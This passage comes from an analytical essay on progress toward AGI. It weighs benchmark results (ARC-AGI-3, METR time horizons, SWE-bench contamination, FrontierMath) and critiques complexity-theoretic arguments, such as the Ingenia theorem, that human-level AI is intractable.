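| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Scores for mathematics and reasoning rose greatly in two and a half years, but scores for three of the ten abilities did not improve. Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts, which is part of the retrieval score. GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes judging whether one shape is a rotated copy of another.

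A plain average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages that punish unevenness more as an exponent *p* falls:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Each *s* is the score on one ability. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. When the result is averaged over values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

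GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on Fourati's choice to replace each zero with one millionth, which keeps the formula from breaking down. If the zero for GPT-5's missing memory were replaced with 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39%. The criticism of plain averages is sound, but nobody knows how much a missing ability should lower the overall score.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), published the same month, used a different method to test newer systems, including two Gemini 3 models. Their strongest abilities included knowledge of facts, language and social understanding. Their weakest included planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The newer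 systems differed more in overall ability than in their relative strengths and weaknesses.

Made-up facts have become less common. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, scores models from −100 to +100, adding a point for a correct answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer and giving nothing for "I don't know". When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8. A year later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a revised version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model could score 54 by answering 77 questions in a hundred correctly and 23 wrongly, or by answering 54 correctly and declining the rest, which an employer would much prefer.

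### Memory that ends with the task

People who learn a new procedure at work rarely forget the old ones. Neural networks often do, because the same parameters serve many skills. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and a network with only two parameters is enough to show how it happens:

output = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

Suppose the network has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, with both parameters at 1. It then trains on a second task, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Since the second input is zero, training changes only *w*₁, raising it to 3. The network now gives 4 instead of 2 on the first task. Parameters of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training finds them only if it continues to include the first task along with the second.

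Developers therefore mix old material with new when they update a model, which is expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module that keeps adjusting itself while the main network stays fixed. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, describes another problem with merging what different copies learn. A copy apprenticed to an accountant and a copy apprenticed to a therapist would change the same network in different directions, and the accountant's copy would also have learned clients' secrets.

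In the meantime, developers use a long context window, or notes that the system can look up, as substitutes. Even tests of long-term memory mostly compare these substitutes. In *MemGround* (2026), models play detective games in which an early clue may matter much later. The models use either the context window or an external memory program, and none of them changes its own parameters.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests agents on 842 tasks, with and without a written specification of the skill they need. With the specification, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the models tested, fully completing 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 21.7% without it. Even with this help, it did not fully complete most of the tasks. Results by field ranged from 62.8% for knowledge tasks to 24.9% for technology. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

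The substitutes for lasting learning are improving quickly, which narrows the gap for jobs where someone can write down what matters. Lasting learning itself shows much less sign of progress.

### The argument from frozen skills

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill. Training changes a network's parameters by small amounts, since large changes would damage what it already knows, so it usually needs many examples of anything new. Reinforcement learning is especially inefficient on long tasks. As *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out, the system gets roughly one bit of information, success or failure, from each attempt, even if the attempt takes a month.

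The November 2025 forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* uses this weakness to argue against AGI. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little new data. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar could not learn the game from scratch, so it first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself.

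The post's comparison is a hypothetical professional who reaches that level at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth. Even with this deliberate exaggeration, which amounts to about 23 years of play, the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. According to the post, AlphaStar's rise also stalled within the top league, perhaps because the league was so small that the same people played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. The post argues that a skill that can't adapt to an opponent is hardly a skill. AlphaStar might win a five-game match in one sitting, but a person would win a hundred-game match spread over a month.

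The post then argues that more data cannot make up for slow learning, because for most human skills the data does not exist. For example, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available, and high-stakes negotiations happen in private. The post also claims that no language model has ever produced a correct new idea in any field. Later results in research mathematics have made that claim out of date, but the rest of the argument needs a more careful test.

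The StarCraft comparison counts all of AlphaStar's experience but leaves out much of what the human brought to the game. A professional player starts with an evolved brain and a childhood's learning about objects, maps and other people's intentions, while AlphaStar started with random parameters. A fairer comparison would measure how much practice a system that already knows a great deal needs to learn something unfamiliar.

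### Learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions. Players must find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning and then plan a way to win. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), which uses the games to test another system, reports that 25 games are public and two further sets of 55 are not released for general use.

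The scoring rewards quick learning as well as success. If a typical human needs *h* actions to complete a level and the system needs *a*, the system earns

level score = min(1, *h*/*a*)²

and later levels count for more. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. To find *h*, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median among those who completed the level.

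People can solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 test, but the best AI systems scored below 1% when ARC Prize published its paper on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). About five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same hidden games, depending on the harness, which is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. Both results are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

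With the official harness, the model had to rely on whatever notes it chose to write for itself. OpenAI had examined that harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons why a model might struggle. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

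The second harness gave Astra the same two advantages, and they made more difference than extra thinking did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, compared with 62.7% at maximum reasoning on the standard one. That run presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so a usable record of earlier play probably mattered too. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

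TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also object that the better harness is proprietary. That is a good reason not to use it to rank companies, but the objection matters less for judging what Astra can do, because nobody would test a person by wiping their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to succeed with the standard harness by taking good enough notes.

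Even a score of 62.7% may be better than an ordinary player's. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the hidden games may differ in difficulty from the public ones. But the claim that people can solve every game clearly doesn't mean that each person can. On the better harness, Astra at maximum reasoning needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

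This result seriously weakens the frozen-skills argument. Astra learned unfamiliar games from less practice than people needed, even though its parameters did not change while it played and all the learning took place in its context. In 2025, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubted that models could really learn new ideas this way, because if they could, they would be able to solve ARC puzzles, which models can now do.

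Part of the argument still holds. Astra was trained on more text than any person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and OpenAI was free to train it on games like the 25 public ones. Chollet's measure of intelligence accounts for such experience, but the action count does not. The games also have fixed rules and no opponents who adapt. Astra's result therefore provides little evidence about how it would handle a month-long StarCraft rivalry, or the work of a therapist who learns over a year which of her methods work. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

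### Long tasks and the price of reliability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures reliability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵏ*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%, so *h* is its 50% time horizon.

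| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowers the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies outside the data and can only be estimated by extrapolating the curve. Astra's true horizon could be a few days or much longer.

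A 50% success rate is far too low for most work. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, could complete tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success, but only 27-minute tasks with 80% success. Those two figures imply that *k* is about 0.59. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes. The two-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR's uncertainty range for the 50% figure ran from under two hours to over twenty.

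The usual explanation for failure on long tasks is that small mistakes add up, as in Yann LeCun's argument about tokens. If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because log 0.8 / log 0.5 is 0.32. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but the measured figure is 27. The model evidently failed many fairly short tasks, which should leave little time for mistakes to add up, perhaps because it lacked a particular skill or piece of knowledge.

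Models' failures are harder to predict than those of people, who can usually do the easier tasks in a profession if they can do the hardest. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional work across many fields, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored between roughly 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. About three quarters of the failures in that test came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and far fewer came from poor execution. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 63.4%, but averaged below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks.

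Reliability is nevertheless improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months, roughly as fast as the 50% horizon. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a longer task isn't necessarily harder, since a robot that can assemble ten bookshelves can presumably assemble twenty. It argues that length matters so regularly because longer projects tend to need additional skills, such as dividing up the work, trying several designs or noticing that the plan was wrong. If so, the trend could slow when projects start to depend on skills that short tasks don't require.

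### Video and physical skill

A language model predicts words, but video has no such convenient units. One second of uncompressed high-definition video contains about 187 million bytes, nearly all of them irrelevant to what happens next. Suppose a ball is about to roll either left or right around a post. A network trained to minimize its error on each pixel does best by averaging the two outcomes and drawing a faint ball on both sides, which can't happen.

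LeCun's proposed design avoids this by predicting an abstract summary of the scene. In June 2025 his team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. Controlling robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, it picked up and placed new objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. So *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* already went too far in claiming that models cannot learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text.

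But grasping a cup is an easy test of what someone can learn by watching. In the same month another group at Meta published IntPhys 2, a test in which viewers compare pairs of clips and judge which events are physically possible, such as whether an object can vanish behind a screen. People were almost always right, while most models did no better than chance. The low scores for object permanence in August 2026 suggest this gap is closing slowly, although they come from a different kind of test.

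Physical skills present the same difficulty and several more, as Moravec's paradox would lead one to expect. The internet has trillions of words but almost no record of how hard a hand presses on a slippery plate. A robot must also react within a fraction of a second, each practice attempt takes real time, and a failed one may break something.

Robots can improve at a task with practice. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, reported in November 2025 that reinforcement learning on real robots had more than doubled their output on its hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. One of its robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours, which is reliable enough to be useful, but it had been trained on that task. At about the same time, the winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest on 50 simulated household chores, scored only 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores.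 Robots have begun to master particular jobs, but a machine that could cook dinner in any kitchen still seems several large improvements away. Definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive skills do not require that ability.

### How long earlier gaps lasted

The ARC tests give the clearest record of how long a gap can last, because Chollet designed each one around something that people found easy and the models of the time could not do.

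| Test | Released | Early AI result | Later AI result | Time between release and later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 months |

The first gap closed abruptly. GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024, and then reasoning models solved most of the test within months. ARC-AGI-2 followed a similar course. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, in a median of 2.2 minutes. GPT-5 Pro reached about 18% in 2025, and by February 2026 Gemini was well above the human success rate. Extending the trend in early 2024 would have produced a forecast that was far too pessimistic. The same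 method might now be too optimistic about a gap that needs another new idea.

The shrinking times also exaggerate how fast weaknesses in general disappear. Laboratories ignored the first test for years but competed to beat the later ones. All three tests use on-screen puzzles with answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best under these conditions. Progress has been less dramatic where success is hard to score. AI systems scored zero on lasting memory in both 2023 and 2025, and people have been trying to build a robot servant since the 1960s.

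Driving is a case between the puzzles and the robot servant. In August 2025 *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasted teenagers, who learn to drive in under 100 hours, with the driverless-car company Waymo, which had logged millions of hours and was still working up to motorways and snow. Waymo began carrying the public on motorways in three American regions that November, more than 16 years after the project started at Google.

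### Do the tests overstate ability?

These measurements are less useful if developers can raise a score without improving the ability behind it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, invoke Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One way this happens is contamination, when test questions or their answers get into the training data. In one study they cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing words, which is hard to do without having seen the question before.

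The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from public software projects. A model solves a problem if its repair passes the project's own tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of those problems, such as tests that rejected correct repairs. It also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

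Contamination makes a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look worse. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers might score around 84%. A score far above that would be a reason to suspect contamination. The top models were close to 80% by then.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, which is partly built from private code. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. They concede that some of the drop reflects longer and harder tasks. They also conclude more broadly that high benchmark scores mainly reflect overlap between training data and test data. This does not fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because Astra had to discover the rules of games that are not public, although a developer can practise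 on the same type of game.

### Paid work and research

Tests based on paid work are harder to game, but their results differ widely. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the expert in 70.9% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published two months earlier, used 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

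The tests used different models, but the results probably differ mainly because the tasks do. Each GDPval task comes with the relevant documents and requires one well-defined product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. A freelance project typically took a human more than 11 hours, and may require several kinds of software, files that fit together and judgment about whether an animation looks right. Both results are also about a year old, which is a long time given how fast METR's time horizons have grown. The 2.5% result is good evidence that exam scores overstated practical ability in 2025, but much weaker evidence about Astra.

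Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent, though very small, test of research ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, which would have been remarkable two years earlier, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

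Two rejections would not be surprising even for competent human researchers. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, so two typical submissions would both be rejected more than half the time. The original authors may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But they knew the problems better than any conference reviewer, and their verdict fits other evidence. *Agents' Last Exam* found that agents failed more often because they chose the wrong approach than because they carried out a good one badly.

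## Is human-level intelligence too hard to compute or to learn?

Benchmarks and workplace tests measure only existing systems, but a mathematical proof could rule out future ones. In 2024 six researchers from cognitive science, computer science and philosophy published what they believe is such a proof. They claim that the search for the right program is intractable, meaning that it would take far more time and data than anyone could ever have. They don't claim that AGI is impossible in principle, because they accept that the mind may be a kind of computation.

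### How a small problem becomes too large

Suppose you are drawing up a guest list that must meet conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays at home". Each person is either on the list or off it, so *n* people allow 2ⁿ different lists. For 20 people that is about a million lists, which a computer that checks a billion per second can get through in a thousandth of a second. For 60 people it may need 37 years, and for 90 it may need 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more people in the same time.

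Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call the guest-list problem satisfiability, and nobody has found a method that is fast for every list of conditions. Satisfiability belongs to NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

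### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They describe each situation *s* that a person might face as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and each possible behaviour as another such string. Of all the possible behaviours *B*, they call the smaller set that a person might show in situation *s* *Bₛ*.

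Dr Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution *D*, which captures the situations people meet and what they do in them. Each sample is one situation paired with one behaviour, free of errors and irrelevant detail. From the samples she must produce a program *A* that is no longer than a limit *K*, which stands for the memory she has available. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program succeeds if

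*P*(*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*) ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours, the fraction is 25%. The margin *ε*(*n*) only has to be non-negligible, which means it shrinks no faster than 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d*. If situations are 100 digits long and *d* = 2, a score of 25.01% is enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is also non-negligible.

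The theorem is that no tractable method can do this. The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. You receive samples that each pair a string *x* of *n* digits with a single digit *y*. You also receive a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program no longer than *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
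2. No program that short is right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*γ*)), where *γ* is a constant between 0 and 1.

If *n* is 10,000 and *γ* is ½, the extra term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so in the second case no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which case you are in. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this is intractable, even though the cases are so different.

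Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could then treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, set *K* equal to *k*, and run her method on the samples. You would test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat the procedure many times and keep the best program. In the first case a perfect program exists, so her method would eventually find one that does clearly better than a coin toss. In the second case no program can do that. You could therefore tell from the best score which case you were in, and you would have a fast solution to a problem that has no fast solution.

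Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard, so the theorem depends on an unproved assumption. The procedure uses random samples and may occasionally give a wrong answer, so the assumption must be that even such procedures cannot solve every NP problem quickly. Nearly all experts accept this assumption, and the main objection to the theorem does not depend on it.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

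Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one whole capacity such as language. They argue that existing systems cannot have solved the problem, because developers either use fast methods or stop slow ones early. They call these systems "decoys" that seem human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones.

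They also rule out building a mind by engineering each skill separately. If engineers could quickly model each skill and quickly combine the results, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind, which would contradict the theorem.

However much AI improves, they write, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right in nearly all of them. If each situation is described by 1,000 binary digits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations. A system that went wrong in one out of a million would go wrong in about 2⁹⁸⁰ of them and be right in the other 99.9999%.

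They also say that existing systems fail even the theorem's very low standard, which is hard to believe. Suppose the behaviours are 20-character replies made up only of letters and spaces. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ of these. Even if a billion were acceptable, random typing would produce one less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts, so a chatbot that gave a sensible reply one time in a hundred would do enormously better than chance. They could correctly answer that the margin over chance has to hold up as situations get longer, because the theorem is about growth. But then no test at a single size could show a system failing the standard. So they are deducing the failure of today's systems from the theorem, and that deduction is only as good as the theorem's connection to real people.

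### Two meanings of *D*

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this connection is missing. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but their proof allows *D* to be any distribution that an efficient process can sample from. A method that learned human behaviour well might still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it would not help solve that problem.

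The proof therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which has been familiar since the 1980s. For example, *y* might come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from examples. To rule out AGI this way, the proof would have to show that every fast learning method fails on the distribution of human behaviour. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is that hard to learn.

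Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", the collection of labelled photographs on which Geoffrey Hinton and his students won their contest in 2012. Every step of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no network can feasibly learn to label those photographs. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Machines do both, so something in the argument must be wrong.

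Van Rooij and colleagues' result gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the real difficulty. They regard it as a lower bound because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and asked very little of her, but they also made her task harder by letting *D* be almost anything.

The limit on program size causes another problem. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of length *k* does better than chance, but a longer one might. A learner allowed to return longer programs could then do well in both cases, so its score would no longer distinguish them. Developers rarely want the shortest program, and they often use networks with far more parameters than a task needs. This problem matters less than the one Guerzhoy found, because fast learners of any size seem unable to break well-designed ciphers.

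According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the theorem covers only distributions that an efficient process can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since such a process can easily produce nonsense that no person would write.

A more promising defence is that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including a hash function, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary procedures in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps and those steps are in the data, learning becomes easier. If the data leaves out something essential, such as a secret key, no learner can succeed, but the problem is no longer a natural one. People couldn't infer a hash function from its outputs either. They learn it by reading a description, and a machine would only have to do the same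 to match them.

### Hard in general, easy in particular

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability in general is hard. Suppose every condition on the guest list mentions only two people:

- Ann comes or Bob comes.
- If Bob comes, Carl comes.
- If Carl comes, Ann comes.

If Ann is left out, Bob must come, so Carl must come, so Ann must come, which is a contradiction. Ann therefore has to be on the list, and you know this without looking at any other list. When each condition mentions only two people, deciding about one of them either satisfies the condition or settles the other person, so each guess leads to a single chain of consequences. If the chain ends without a contradiction, you can keep all its choices. With 90 people there are at most 180 chains, two for each person, and each chain settles at most 90 people. That is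 at most 16,200 steps, although there are more than 10²⁷ possible lists.

If a condition has three names, such as "Ann, Bob or Dana comes", leaving Ann out does not settle who must come, because either Bob or Dana would satisfy the condition. In a long list of such conditions, you may have to try both, and each choice may split again, so after 40 splits there are about a trillion branches. Going from two names per condition to three is enough to turn an easy kind of problem into an NP-hard one.

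Even among problems with three or more names, many are easy in practice. Engineers who check computer chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of unknowns, because real designs have a structure that a good program can exploit. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case and does not determine how hard typical cases are, or the cases people need to solve.

Learning theory has the same gap. In *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima point out that the standard model of learning is worst-case in two ways, since a learner must cope with every function in a class and every distribution of examples. Heuristica is an imaginary world in which some NP problems are hard but typical ones are easy. In other work, they show that a form of learning from past observations would be feasible if NP problems were easy on average. We probably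 don't live in Heuristica, because modern cryptography needs problems that are hard on average and seems to be secure. But the example shows that an NP-hardness result does not by itself make useful learning infeasible.

Guerzhoy says that neither side has proved its case on whether human behaviour is learnable. Some evidence supports his side, though. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regular structure. Language models would not predict text as well as they do if writing were anything like the output of a hash function.

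### Inductive bias, and the case of children

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but another formula produces the same four numbers and then 37. A learner has to prefer some rules to others before it sees any data, and this preference is its inductive bias. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Some learners work well in our world because their biases suit it.

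The convolutional networks that first did well on ImageNet have a helpful bias of this kind. They look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would make this bias useless. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a good enough bias for AGI, but he knows of no proof that finding one is impossible.

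Children are strong evidence that a suitable bias exists. A ten-year-old has been awake for roughly 50,000 hours and has learned to speak, joke, argue and guess what other people are thinking. If the theorem applied to human behaviour and to every possible learner, no child could do this. Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so they can't reply that a child's brain does something no computer could do.

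They could reply that evolution had already developed most of what human intelligence requires, through a search that may have been too long for anyone to repeat. How much computation evolution used is very uncertain. An engineer can also aim for human-like behaviour, whereas evolution had no particular target. Evolution's success does not show that such searches usually succeed, because if it had failed, we would not be here to ask.

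All of this limits what evolution can tell us, but it does not apply to childhood. Almost every child learns to behave like a human being, so luck can't be the explanation. The learning is therefore feasible for at least one kind of learner, though it is uncertain how hard it would be to find another. The human genome holds less information than the file of a large language model, so the starting point is not enormous. But even a short specification can be very hard to find among all the possible ones. Unlike evolution, engineers can study brains, reason about designs and train a machine on what people have written. The Ingenia theorem gives no estimate of how much this would help.

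### What the authors have said since

Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the conclusion without answering Guerzhoy. They write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In a footnote they concede that AI may predict or imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and that the theorem rules out doing so only across all domains.

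This concession doesn't deal with the ImageNet example, because the theorem doesn't distinguish limited tasks from general ones. Its proof treats situations and behaviours simply as strings of digits, so it would apply equally to photographs. Guerzhoy's point is that if limited tasks are learnable because they have a helpful structure, we have to ask whether human behaviour as a whole has one too.

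*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, the version published in 2026, is more cautious in places. The preprint states that machine learning will not produce tractable accounts of general human capacities such as reasoning and planning. The published version states only that there is no good reason to expect such accounts. It still does not answer the objection about *D*.

The published version also argues that existing models of the mind are either tractable but limited to a narrow range of inputs, or general but in need of impractical amounts of time or memory. This is a fair criticism of the models. But human brains reason and plan about all sorts of things with limited resources, so if thinking is computation, there must be a tractable method that the models don't capture. The pattern suggests that this method is hard to find by writing theories. It is weaker evidence that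 the method is hard to find by training, because training can produce a working system that nobody has a theory of.

### Is mathematics bound to stay hard?

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, use hardness results to argue for a narrower prediction, that settling open questions in mathematics will remain inherently difficult despite AI. They expect computers to become increasingly useful for calculating, checking proofs and suggesting conjectures, but they think finding proofs is different because it involves a search without any fixed limit.

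To make this precise, they fix a set of axioms and rules of logic and ask whether a given statement has a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every statement. Checking a finished proof is quick, and if you only want proofs up to a certain length, you can in principle find them by trying every possible string of symbols. But with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and the general problem of finding such proofs is NP-hard.

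Dean and Naibo consider three mathematical results found by computer that might seem to refute them. In 1996 a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, a question about the algebra of logic that had been open for about 60 years. In 2016 a program for satisfiability problems showed that you can't colour the whole numbers up to 7,825 red and blue without giving three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² the same colour. More recently, a language model working with other software found larger cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. Dean and Naibo describe the method in all three cases as refined brute force, which generates candidates and tests them. They also argue that all three results have a simple logical form, because each amounts to the claim that some finite object exists, and a computer can check the object once it is found.

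Their argument has the same weakness as the Ingenia theorem. The hardness results concern all possible statements, but mathematicians choose which ones to work on, and they prefer questions that connect with existing theory and seem solvable. Chess shows that a general hardness result may mean little for the cases people care about. Perfect play takes exponential time on boards of unlimited size, but programs have played better than any human on the ordinary board for decades.

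The thesis is also less pessimistic about AGI than it first appears. Dean and Naibo think that open questions will stay hard for computers "for essentially the same reason" that they are hard for people. A machine that had as much difficulty with mathematics as a good mathematician does would be consistent with their thesis, and it would match people at mathematics. They are arguing against the idea that a machine could make research mathematics routine.

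### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

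The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after a review addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 100%. The result has limited bearing on Dean and Naibo's thesis, because somebody already knew the answers. A system that solves such problems has some of the skills of a research mathematician, but it has not settled an open question.

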